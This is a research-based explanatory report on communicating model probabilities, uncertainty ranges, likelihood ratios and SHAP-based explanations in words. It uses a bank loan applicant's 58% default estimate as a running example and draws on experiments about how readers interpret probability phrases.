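Four further experiments, with 1,771 participants in total, extended this from ratings to decisions based on a financial expert's forecast. People interpreted low-probability forecasts more pessimistically when they were given in words rather than equivalent numbers. Participants also inferred recommendations that matched the direction of the phrase, and these inferences statistically accounted for the effect of format on their decisions.

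The implied recommendation affects how readers judge the forecaster afterwards. Collins and Mandel told participants that they had followed the forecast, then told them whether the stock had risen or fallen. If it rose after a low forecast, an advisor who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given a number, with a gap of 0.80 standard deviations. If it fell, the advisor who had said "unlikely" ended up with more credibility, with a gap of 0.46. An earlier experiment with 258 people found the same pattern. After high forecasts, the format made no difference.

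Credibility depended heavily on whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel controlled for this, the accuracy of the stated probability had almost no further effect. A bank that judges its model by how its staff feel about past reports may therefore be judging the phrases in those reports rather than the model's accuracy.

A forecaster can exploit this. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report that when an improbable event occurs, people think better of a forecaster who gave it "a small chance" than of one who called it "doubtful". They also report that a wrong forecast damages credibility more when the word comes before the number, as in "unlikely, 20%", than when the number comes first.

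None of these studies shows which phrase leads to better decisions, since that depends on what each mistake costs. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, set the costs themselves. In their game, 55 students decided whether to evacuate an area after reading a landslide forecast. Some forecasts used the IPCC's phrases, such as "unlikely", and others used positive equivalents, such as "a small probability". A correct evacuation earned 20 points and an unnecessary one cost 5. Staying put earned nothing if there was no landslide and cost 50 points if there was. With a landslide probability of $p$, evacuating is the better choice when

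$$20p - 5(1-p) > -50p,$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 6.7%. Players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions with the IPCC's phrases and 6% with the positive ones. They evacuated unnecessarily in 17% and 31%. The positive phrases thus led to more mistakes overall, 37% against 28%, but players earned more points with them because the extra mistakes were cheap. If evacuations had been expensive and landslides mild, the IPCC's phrases could have come out ahead.

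### Base rates, severity and politeness

Readers also interpret a phrase differently depending on the event it describes. Juanchich and colleagues remark in the landslide paper that it may make sense to carry an umbrella when rain is "unlikely" in London but not when it is "unlikely" in Madrid. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the perceived base rate, meaning how common people think an event is in general, as one reason people assign different numbers to the same word in different contexts. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox studied this effect in 1986.

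The loan officer can count the same information twice if she makes this adjustment. Suppose her bank uses "likely" for default probabilities between 55 and 80%, and she knows few customers default. She may reasonably guess that the applicant's probability is nearer 55% than 80%, since high scores are probably rare there. But if she goes below 55% because defaults are rare, she is adjusting for something the model's estimate should already reflect.

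The effect of severity is harder to interpret because serious illnesses are often rarer than mild ones, which makes severity easy to confuse with base rates. Weber and Hilton (1990) studied the two together. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) attributed the effect of severity to politeness. A doctor who thinks a tumor is probably malignant may soften the news by saying it is "possibly" malignant. A patient who expects such tact will take "possibly" to mean a higher probability for a tumor than for a minor complaint.

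Speakers soften bad news. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which people had to tell a friend that his stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare his feelings were more likely to call it "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform him were more likely to say "evenly probable". Listeners don't always correct for this. Teigen reports that patients often recognize such understatements, but Dhami and Mandel report that listeners in two-person exchanges can judge severe events to be less probable than milder ones.

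Tact may not be the whole explanation. Harris and Corner (2011) studied severity in statements about environmental risks, where there is no patient to comfort, so politeness would not easily explain an effect there. Tact still matters for refusal letters, because an applicant who reads that the bank sees "some risk" may assume that the bank is being kind and really thinks the risk is high. If software chose the phrase from a table of scores, the applicant has adjusted for politeness that the phrase didn't contain.

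### The extremity effect

Many models predict a quantity, such as how much money a bank will lose, rather than whether something will happen, and people use the same probability words differently for quantities. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková showed people how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". People typically wrote 3.5 hours, even when only 5 to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long. For "certain" they chose 1.5 hours, which every battery had reached.

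Teigen calls this preference for the ends of the range the *extremity effect*. "Unlikely" can even lead people to choose values beyond the range. Juanchich and colleagues showed people a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise. When asked to name an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% of those asked about "a small possibility". The 86% who answered all three comprehension questions correctly chose such amounts just as often as the others, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the result.

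By contrast, people associate "likely" with values in the middle of a range. In a study of projected highway costs, 79% of participants said that a cost between $100 million and $110 million was likely, although its probability was only 16%. Few said so of the highest or lowest costs, which also had a 16% probability. People seem to call an amount likely when it is typical, whatever its probability.

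The official scales do not account for this, because they assume a yes-or-no outcome. If a bank's report warns of "a possible loss of €8,000", some readers will take €8,000 as the worst case, and others may think it has an appreciable chance of happening. Writing "there is a 10% chance of losing more than €6,000" makes either mistake less likely. The earlier experiment on word order suggested that putting the number before any phrase also weakens readers' tendency to think of extreme outcomes.

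### When the inference is reasonable

A listener who hears "some possibility" learns something besides a probability, because speakers have reasons for choosing that phrase over "quite uncertain". So when the wording changes a decision but the probability is the same, the effect isn't necessarily a bias. Teigen cites an experiment in which speakers typically described a probability that had risen from 30% to 60% as "probable", but one that had fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". Dhami and Mandel add that listeners can infer from a phrase what the speaker had originally expected, and that these inferences match how speakers use the phrases. Listeners draw no such inferences from exact numbers. If Marianne's doctor had said "some possibility", it would have been sensible to assume that he thought the treatment was worth trying.

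Participants in the migraine experiment read the phrases as if a real doctor had chosen them, when in fact the experimenters had assigned them. The experiment therefore shows that people draw an inference from the choice of phrase, but not whether the participants were wrong to do so. Outside the laboratory, whether the inference misleads people depends on how the writer came to use the phrase.

A probability phrase's extra meaning most clearly misleads readers when a fixed scale dictates the phrase. In ordinary conversation, people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who has given a higher figure. Juanchich and colleagues asked readers about a scientist in a panel discussion who called a 3°C rise "unlikely", and 48% thought this scientist disagreed with the others. Only 22% thought so when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". But an IPCC author who writes "unlikely" may not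 be contradicting anyone, since the IPCC's scale prescribes the word for any probability below 33%.

Naming the IPCC as the source did not correct the mistake. In an experiment with 802 people, readers guessed on average that about 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with the IPCC's statement that warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C. The average guess was 59 when the statement used "a small probability" and 62 when it used "a 10–33% probability". People who knew of the IPCC showed the same pattern. The wording had no detectable effect on how worried people were, but it did have one in a later experiment with 873 people. The wording also mattered less when the predicted warming was greater than people expected.

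The landslide game is closer to a model report. The two sets of phrases came with the same landslide frequencies, so a player gained nothing by evacuating more often for "a small probability" than for "unlikely". Players saw the result of every decision, yet the phrases still affected them in the final rounds. But each phrase appeared only six times, too few for anyone to learn how often landslides followed it. A loan officer who reads hundreds of reports might learn to ignore the difference in wording.

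Software that converts 0.58 into "likely to default" isn't correcting an earlier estimate or giving an opinion about the applicant. A loan officer who reads the phrase as a recommendation is therefore wrong about its source, though she may be right that the bank wants to discourage lending, if it chose the template for that purpose. A language model's phrasing is less predictable than a template's, but the officer has no more reason to think that "doubtful" reflects a considered judgment of this applicant.

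*Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) examines what people conclude from two forecasts of the same event. People raise their estimate when both phrases are positive and lower it when both are negative. For example, if two analysts each call a profit "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". This can be sound reasoning if the analysts worked independently, but it is a mistake if both reports restate the same model's 58%.

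### Three ways to write 0.58

The loan applicant has a 58% chance of defaulting and a 42% chance of repaying. Here are three ways to put this into words, with predictions based on the experiments above. Nobody has tested these sentences on loan officers.

| Sentence | Reasons it brings to mind | Advice the officer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| "There is some chance of repayment." | Good credit history | Consider lending |
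| "It is doubtful that it will be repaid." | Long loan, low balance | Refuse |
| "The applicant is likely to default." | Long loan, low balance | Refuse |

Suppose officers read "some chance" and "doubtful" as a 30 to 35% chance of repayment, in line with the two phrases about Marianne's treatment. They would then put the risk of default at 65 to 70% after reading either sentence, a belief shift of 7 to 12 points. An officer who read "some chance" would think the applicant riskier than the model estimated, but would still be more willing to lend than one who read "doubtful". "Likely to default" might convey the number better, with a shift of 1 to 15 points depending on which group of readers the officers resemble.

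The three sentences also suggest different earlier expectations. The model's average prediction is a 30% risk of default, and this applicant's is 58%. Speakers who have seen a probability rise like this tend to use a positive phrase, so "likely to default" fits. The chance of repayment has fallen from 70% to 42%, so the negative phrase "doubtful that it will be repaid" fits too. "Some chance of repayment" would be a natural reply to a colleague who had called the applicant hopeless, but the model's output includes no such earlier judgment.

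The gap between the first two sentences would probably be smaller than it was for Marianne, because a bank officer who must refuse at 50% can ignore the tone if she knows the number. The phrase matters more if she has discretion over borderline cases or sees no number. "Likely to default" is consistent with that rule, but it may still discourage her from taking a second look at an applicant only eight points over the limit.

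### Checking a phrase for an unintended recommendation

A writer can run the "because" test on a draft by giving a few colleagues the sentence without the rest of the report, adding "because", and asking them to finish it. If they all give reasons the borrower would default, even though the model's output also contains a good credit history, the phrase is steering them toward default. In Teigen and Brun's tests, people gave reasons on both sides only for phrases that explicitly allowed for both outcomes, such as "a fifty-fifty chance".

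The test also has to cover the surrounding text. *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts* (Flugstad and Windschitl, 2003) found that positive reasons for a doctor's estimate made people more optimistic about a hypothetical operation. Labels can have a similar effect, even beside an exact number. Teigen cites a study in which people found complications that affect 2 in 1,000 patients more worrying when they were labelled "high risk" than when they were labelled "low risk". A writer who adds "(high risk)" after "58%" should therefore test the label too.

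A second check, based on Collins and Mandel's questions, is to ask readers what probability they think the report gives and, separately, whether they think it recommends approving or refusing the loan. A new group then answers the same questions about a version that uses a phrase with the opposite direction. If the two groups agree on the probability but not on the recommendation, the wording caused the disagreement.

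When a phrase fails, the simplest repair is to name both outcomes:

> The model estimates a 58% chance that this applicant will default and a 42% chance that the applicant will repay. The bank refuses loans when the chance of default is 50% or higher.

Teigen likewise advises experts to express an estimate in more than one way, for example as "likely, but far from certain". Changing every negative phrase to a positive one would not make a report neutral, as the unnecessary evacuations in the landslide game show. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for improbable but serious climate risks, to stop people from dismissing them.

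Sometimes the bank does want to recommend refusing a loan. Collins and Mandel propose separating forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecasts and reasoned arguments for the advice. The report would give the 58%, and a separate sentence would recommend refusing the loan and explain why. The officer could then disagree with the advice without doubting the number.

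## Expressing uncertain estimates and weak evidence

A loan officer who reads that an applicant has a 58% chance of defaulting can't tell from the figure how stable the estimate is. Retrained versions of the bank's model gave this applicant anything from 45% to 70%. She also can't tell how far a new piece of evidence, such as a bounced payment, should change her earlier belief. Writers can easily merge both of these with the probability when they put it into words. "He will probably default, but we can't be sure" might describe a stable estimate of 80% or an unstable one of 58%, and "there is weak evidence that he will default" can leave a reader thinking that he won't.

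### Sampling error and doubt about the model

Official figures for early 2018 showed that UK unemployment had fallen by an estimated 116,000 over the previous year, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The range reflects *sampling error*, because statisticians questioned only part of the population and a different sample would have produced a different figure. The loan model's range likewise depends on which applicants happen to be in the training data.

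Neither range covers doubt about the method. If the bank trained its model on loans made before a recession, every retrained version will share that flaw, and their estimates may be close to each other but wrong. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) calls doubt about a number *direct* uncertainty and doubt about the evidence behind it *indirect* uncertainty. Writers usually express direct uncertainty as a range and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats. A narrow range without the caveats can make an estimate based on poor evidence look reliable.

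The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* sorts the results of an uncertainty analysis into eight types, most of which have a counterpart in the loan case. An assessor can give a bare conclusion ("refuse"), name a source of doubt ("few of the training loans were this long"), describe the size or direction of the likely error ("the estimate may be too high"), or say the question is unresolved. The other four types are numerical: a precise probability (58%), an approximate one (45 to 70%), a full distribution of possible values, and a "two-dimensional" distribution, which separates real variation between cases from uncertainty about that variation.

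The research behind the guidance is thin. The Authority held focus groups in 2016 and ran a multilingual online survey in 2017, which covered messages for only four of the eight types. The guidance acknowledges weaknesses in the design and execution of both studies, and some of its advice is based only on judgment.

### "Likely, with low confidence"

US intelligence analysts report their confidence in a judgment separately from its probability. A National Intelligence Estimate may rate that confidence as high, moderate or low. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid answer. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious doubts about their sources. "Likely, with low confidence" therefore means that the analysts estimate a probability of 55 to 80%, the ICD 203 range for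 "likely", from weak evidence.

A reader who doesn't know that intelligence reports rate confidence separately from probability will probably take "low confidence" to mean that the event is less likely. In everyday English, "I'm not confident that she'll repay" means that she probably won't. Teigen cites an analysis of newspaper articles by Ülkümen and colleagues, who found that writers mostly use words such as "confident" and "certain" for a person's knowledge, and "likely" and "chance" for events in the world. But people attach percentages to both kinds of word. In another study that Teigen cites, participants said "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race, but "it is 60% certain" for the same outcome. Readers can therefore mistake "low confidence" for a second, lower probability. These studies didn't use intelligence reports, so they can't show how often readers of an estimate make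 this mistake.

An officer who lowers a 58% estimate to 45% because of "low confidence" changes the decision from refusal to approval. Poor evidence doesn't justify that by itself, because the estimate could as easily be too low as too high. Writers can make the same mistake. When their information was poor, intelligence analysts have often softened the probability instead of explaining what was wrong with the information. If the reader then lowers it again, the same doubt is counted twice.

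ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, but the reader still has to guess what "low confidence" means. A bank can replace the label with the reason for it, for example that the model's training data included only 40 loans of this length.

### What readers take from a range

Readers treat the width of a range as a clue to the forecaster's expertise. According to Teigen, precision suggests that someone knows the subject, as long as it is plausible. A forecaster who predicts 40 to 60 cm of sea-level rise may therefore seem better informed than one who predicts 20 to 80 cm, even if the evidence supports only the wider range.

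A range with only one end stated also has a direction, as "a chance" and "doubtful" do. In Teigen's example, "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests a shortfall, although an audience of 150 fits both. The bank could accurately describe the retrained models' estimates as "at least 45%" or "at most 70%", but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. The writer can avoid both impressions by giving both ends of the range.

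Readers may notice a range without paying much attention to its size. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed people a UK unemployment figure with its original range, a range half as wide, or one twice as wide. The width made no reliable difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, probably because they could not tell whether a margin of 71,000 people was large. In a later UK experiment by Kerr and colleagues, people who read that about 555 people a day were dying of COVID-19, "range between 439 and 698", found the figure no more uncertain than people who saw no range. If the report states the 50% limit, a loan officer can judge a range better than these readers could, because she can see whether it reaches the limit.

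People can also read a range selectively. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected which values in a range they thought most probable. An officer who hopes to approve the loan could focus on the 45%, which is one reason to keep the 58% beside the range.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often leave uncertainty out because they expect it to damage their credibility. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Pooling the experiments gave these effects, in standard deviations:

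| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, mainly because readers didn't notice that the word signaled uncertainty. The format of the range mattered somewhat. In one experiment, trust fell when readers got a range without a central figure, or a central figure followed by "±99,000", but not when they got the central figure with both ends of the range.

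The researchers then ran a trial on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the rate was slightly less certain than those who saw "3.9%", but they trusted the number and the statisticians just as much.

Kerr and colleagues found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered their trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning reduced trust in the people responsible for the number.

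*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 had null results. But the type of uncertainty seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting limits to knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (by 0.12). A bank whose two models disagree about an applicant might therefore lose more trust by reporting the disagreement than by giving one model's range.

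It is less clear whether readers' prior beliefs affect how they react to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted similarly to uncertainty about migration figures. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more among readers who already agree with the evidence.

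Trust is also an incomplete test of whether stating a range works. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had assumed a figure was exact should rely on it less once they learn it isn't. Uncertainty can change decisions too. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), people who read that the evidence for a new medicine was uncertain thought the medicine was less effective and were less willing to accept it.

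Hiding uncertainty may lead to a greater loss of trust if a claim later proves wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had stated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among participants for whom the representative had acknowledged uncertainty in the first message.

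### How far evidence should move a reader

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alternative is true. Suppose half of the customers who later default have had a payment bounce in the past year, compared with a tenth of those who repay. A bounced payment then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in favor of default.

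The ratio isn't a probability of default. To get one, the officer needs a *prior*, which is her probability before she learned about the payment, and she must express it as odds. Bayes' theorem gives the rest:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If 10% of customers default, the prior odds are 0.10 to 0.90, or 1/9. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5/9, and converting back gives

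$$\frac{5/9}{1 + 5/9} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36.$$

The same bounced payment would raise the probability of default from 0.01 to about 0.05, or from 0.50 to about 0.83, depending on the prior. The officer therefore can't work out the probability of default from a report that describes only the evidence.

One easy mistake here is to multiply the 10% by five, which gives 50%, the bank's limit for refusal. Another is to take the ratio itself as the odds of default, which gives 5 to 1, or 83%, and ignores the prior. Lawyers call this second mistake the *prosecutor's fallacy*, because it turns "this evidence is five times more probable if he is guilty" into "he is five times more likely to be guilty than innocent".

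### The words forensic laboratories use

Forensic scientists have the most experience putting likelihood ratios into words. An examiner who compares a fingerprint or a shoeprint with a suspect's can judge how strongly the match supports a common source, but leaves the prior probability to the court. Many laboratories then translate the ratio into a phrase. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives one such scale, adapted from European guidelines. The last column, added for this report, shows how each band would change a prior of 10%.

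| Likelihood ratio | Phrase | Probability after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | 18–53% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | 53–92% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | 92–99.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | 99.1–99.91% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | 99.91–99.999% |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Over 99.999% |

The bounced payment more than triples the probability of default, yet on this scale it counts as "weak support". Slightly stronger evidence with the same label could put the applicant over the bank's limit.

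The bands are conventions, and they differ between scales. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) notes that ratios of 30 to 100 are "very strong evidence" on a scale from statistics but "moderate" on the forensic scale. The paper suggests that DNA evidence, which produces enormous ratios, influenced the forensic scales. It finds that face comparisons yield much lower ratios than the usual phrases imply. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) warns that the phrases firearms examiners use may also overstate their evidence.

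### When weak support lowers belief

Jurors can take "weak support" for guilt as a point in the defendant's favor. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) had 494 students and online workers read a summary of a larceny trial with expert evidence of low, moderate or high strength, given as a number or a phrase. As NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* recounts, people who read the low ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but those who read the equivalent phrase, "weak or limited" support, thought him less likely to be guilty, a result called the *weak evidence effect*. A second experiment with 411 people found the effect again for evidence of guilt, but weak support for innocence did not make the defendant look guiltier.

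Martire's group later compared more formats, using a burglary trial and 404 participants. Morrison and colleagues report how many people in each group moved in the wrong direction after weak evidence:

| Format | Share showing the effect |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

The scale seems to help because it lets readers see that "weak" evidence still supports guilt. Eldridge (2019) cautions in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* that the groups differed in other ways too. For instance, only people who saw the whole scale learned that it extended beyond a million. In later studies, a few people also changed their beliefs in the wrong direction, with numbers as well as words, but some of these online participants may not have been paying attention.

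The effect also occurs outside courts and without the word "weak". Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman described it in 2011. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* gives an example in which people estimated the chance that hybrid and electric cars would make up a fifth of the US fleet by 2025. Those who first read weak supporting evidence gave lower estimates than those who didn't, even though other people who saw the same evidence alone judged it favorable.

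Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) argue in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* that it can be sensible to believe a claim less after hearing weak evidence for it. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may conclude that the prosecutor had nothing better. On this account, weak evidence should backfire only when the listener expects the speaker to be trying to persuade and to have picked the strongest argument available. Nobody makes such a choice when a laboratory reports a ratio or a bank's software automatically lists everything that affected a score. A loan officer who reads "the bounced payment provides weak support for default" and becomes more optimistic has wrongly assumed that the software picked its strongest evidence.

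Eldridge discusses a remedy proposed by Marquis and colleagues, which is to state the direction first and then the strength. For the loan, this might be "The bounced payment makes default more likely, though only modestly." Nobody had systematically tested the proposal when she wrote.

### Numbers that readers can't use

Giving readers numbers largely prevents them from changing their beliefs in the wrong direction, but not from changing them too little. Researchers measure this by dividing a reader's odds after the evidence by the odds before it, which gives the reader's effective ratio. An officer who goes from 10% to 20% after learning of the bounced payment has moved from odds of 1/9 to 1/4, so her effective ratio is 2.25 instead of 5. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found much larger gaps. Among people given a ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often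 below ten, and neither words nor numbers consistently solved the problem.

Readers may also distinguish only two levels among large ratios. In a study that tested five values, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect on belief, while 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had about the same effect as one another. Explaining what a ratio means barely helped. In an experiment with video testimony, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who heard none, excluding people whose answers were ambiguous. The rate of the prosecutor's fallacy was 13% with the explanation and 17% without it, which the researchers did not regard as evidence of an improvement.

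The main alternative is *natural frequencies*, which present the evidence as counts from one imagined group, so the prior is already included. Of 1,000 customers, 100 will default, and 50 of those have had a payment bounce. The other 900 will repay, and 90 of those have had one bounce. So 50 of the 140 customers with a bounced payment will default, which is again 36%.

Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared the two formats in a randomized crossover trial, in which 329 medical and psychology students tried both in random order. The students had to work out how many of the people who tested positive for a virus were infected. In the natural-frequency version, 10 of 1,000 people had the virus, and the test was positive for 8 of these 10 and for 95 of the other 990, so the answer was 8 out of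 103. In the likelihood-ratio version, the odds of infection were 10 to 990 and a positive result raised them eightfold, so the answer was 80 to 990.

| Task | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests in a row | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with ratios when there were two tests because they could multiply by eight again, assuming the tests' errors were independent. With natural frequencies, they had to convert the counts to rates and apply those rates to the people who had already tested positive. But even with ratios, about nine in ten students failed this task.

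The students found the ratios harder to understand, with a median rating of −15 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 19 for natural frequencies. Yet the ratios made the test seem more accurate to them (8 against −12), although both formats described the same test, apart from rounding. A format can therefore make a test seem more accurate even when readers find it harder to understand.

A bank that knows the prior can do the calculation and report "36%", along with the counts that explain it. An expert witness can't do this, because the prior depends on the rest of the case. Marquis and colleagues suggest a table listing several priors and the probability that results from each, so that jurors can find the row closest to their own view. The table spares jurors the arithmetic, but earlier experiments with similar charts give little reason to expect that they will follow it exactly.

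### A range that crosses the limit

The loan applicant's 0.58 needs no such calculation, since the model has already combined the evidence. What the officer needs to know is that the range of 0.45 to 0.70 includes estimates on both sides of the bank's limit. Three common wordings would hide this:

| Wording | What the officer would miss |
|---|---|
| "The applicant has an estimated 58% chance of default." | That there is a range at all, since readers tend to overlook "estimated" |
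| "The chance of default is 58%, but it could be somewhat higher or lower." | Whether "somewhat lower" means 55% or 45% |
| "The chance of default could be as high as 70%." | The lower end of the range, where the bank would approve the loan |

The second wording is also the kind that cost the most trust in the experiments. A better version gives the estimate, the limit and both ends of the range, and then states the crossing outright:

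> The model estimates a 58% chance that this applicant will default. The bank refuses loans at 50% or above. When the bank retrained the model on slightly different data, the estimates for this applicant ranged from 45% to 70%, so the bank would have approved the loan using some versions of the model.

The last clause matters because readers in the experiments paid little attention to the width of a range. It is a reason to look for more information before refusing the loan, but not a reason to approve it, since the model's estimate is still 58%. If the bank kept the result of each retraining, it should also report how many fell below 50%, because the same range could occur with 3 or 30 of every 100 versions below that limit.

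## Turning feature attributions into a written explanation

A loan officer who has the estimate, the limit and the range still doesn't know why the estimate is high. Feature attributions are one way to explain it, but language models sometimes reverse a feature's effect when they write it up. Anyone can check the text against a short table, which makes attributions seem easier to put into words than a probability. Yet a text that passes every check can still lead the officer to a conclusion that the numbers don't support.

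### From a SHAP table to a story

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced "XAIstories", which GPT-4 wrote from the output of explanation software. Later researchers have kept the same basic pipeline. A model makes a prediction, and software computes a SHAP value for each feature. The features with the largest values, ignoring sign, become the main points of the explanation. A language model then takes a *prompt* of instructions and data and writes a *narrative*, a connected prose explanation of the prediction.

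For SHAP stories, the prompt described the dataset and the features, explained what SHAP values mean, and gave every feature's value and SHAP value for the person in question. The story had to be plausible, run to at most eight sentences, cover only the most important features, and end with a summary. Van den Bulck and colleagues extended this design in 2026 by naming the three most important features, adding averages for people who had received a favorable decision, and setting a 250-word limit. They also told the language models not to quote SHAP values and to include advice on what the person should do next.

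For the loan applicant, the central part of such a prompt might look like this, with invented feature values:

| Feature | This applicant | Approved applicants | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 60 months | 30 months on average | +0.18 |
| Account balance | €150 | €900 on average | +0.12 |
| Credit history | No missed payments | No missed payments for 70% | −0.07 |

Some information is already lost because the other features appear only as a net contribution of +0.05. That total is small, but six features at +0.05 and five at −0.05 would also produce it, so the narrative could be leaving out six reasons for refusal and five for approval. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that narratives mentioned nearly all of the top three features but, depending on the language model, only 2.5 to 14% of the rest. Some lay readers of XAIstories complained that the stories covered too few features.

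The ban on SHAP values removes the sizes of the effects. "The most important factor" and "the second most important factor" could describe contributions of 0.18 and 0.12 or of 0.30 and 0.01, so the officer can no longer tell whether one feature dominated the estimate or several mattered about equally.

The language model also adds causal claims. "The long loan raised the estimate" describes the model's calculation, while "long loans lead people to default" is a claim about borrowers, and readers may not notice when a fluent paragraph moves from one to the other. Explanations of why a feature mattered go even further beyond the model's calculation. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) call these *assumptions* in *How good is my story?*. In their example, a narrative about a football award explains that fouls hurt a team's chances because people generally don't appreciate aggressive play.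 Nothing in the SHAP table confirms or refutes this. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately asked for such assumptions because they help turn a list of features into a story. But five data scientists who reviewed XAIstories objected to such assumptions, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

Even simple facts can change when feature attributions are turned into a written explanation. In one example from Martens and colleagues, an unemployed loan applicant rents his home and has less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. GPT-4's XAIstory describes him as living in his own house and having "a significant savings amount".

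### Scoring a narrative by hand

*Faithfulness* is agreement between a text and the numbers it was made from. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure it with three scores. *Value accuracy* is the share of feature values, such as the loan's length, that the narrative gives correctly. *Sign accuracy* is the share of features that the narrative correctly presents as raising or lowering the prediction. *Rank accuracy* is the share of features that the narrative places correctly in the order of importance.

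All three scores use the same formula. Let $x_j$ be what the narrative states about feature $j$ (its value, sign or rank), let $x_j^*$ be the truth, and let $T$ be the set of features for which the narrative states anything of that kind. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \delta(x_j, x_j^*),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Here is an invented narrative with several mistakes:

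> We refused your application because the model estimates a 58% chance that you will default. The main reason is your account balance of €150, which leaves you little to fall back on in an emergency. The 72-month loan term also counted against you. Your credit history raised some concern as well, since people who have borrowed before may already be under financial strain.

| Feature | Rank (stated / true) | Sign (stated / true) | Value (stated / true) |
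|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 2 / 1, wrong | + / +, right | 72 / 60 months, wrong |
| Account balance | 1 / 2, wrong | + / +, right | €150 / €150, right |
| Credit history | 3 / 3, right | + / −, wrong | Not stated |
| **Accuracy** | **1/3 = 33%** | **2/3 = 67%** | **1/2 = 50%** |

The scores don't reflect how much each error matters. Swapping the loan and the balance is a single mistake, but it removes two of the three rank points. The sign error removes only one point, yet it is the most serious error because it turns the only factor in the applicant's favor into a third reason for refusal.

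Scores from different papers are not always comparable either. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts an unstated value as correct, so a text that mentions no values gets a perfect score for value accuracy. That rule would raise this narrative's value accuracy from 50% to 67%.

None of the scores covers the narrative's two reasons, about emergencies and financial strain. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch bad reasons with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. This worked on isolated sentences, where perplexity rose for 42 of the 47 assumptions that the researchers rewrote to sound unreasonable. But perplexity did not rise consistently when they reversed the attributions and had language models explain the resulting nonsense, probably because the models generated plausible reasons for it.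 He and Martens also tried the measure but dropped it.

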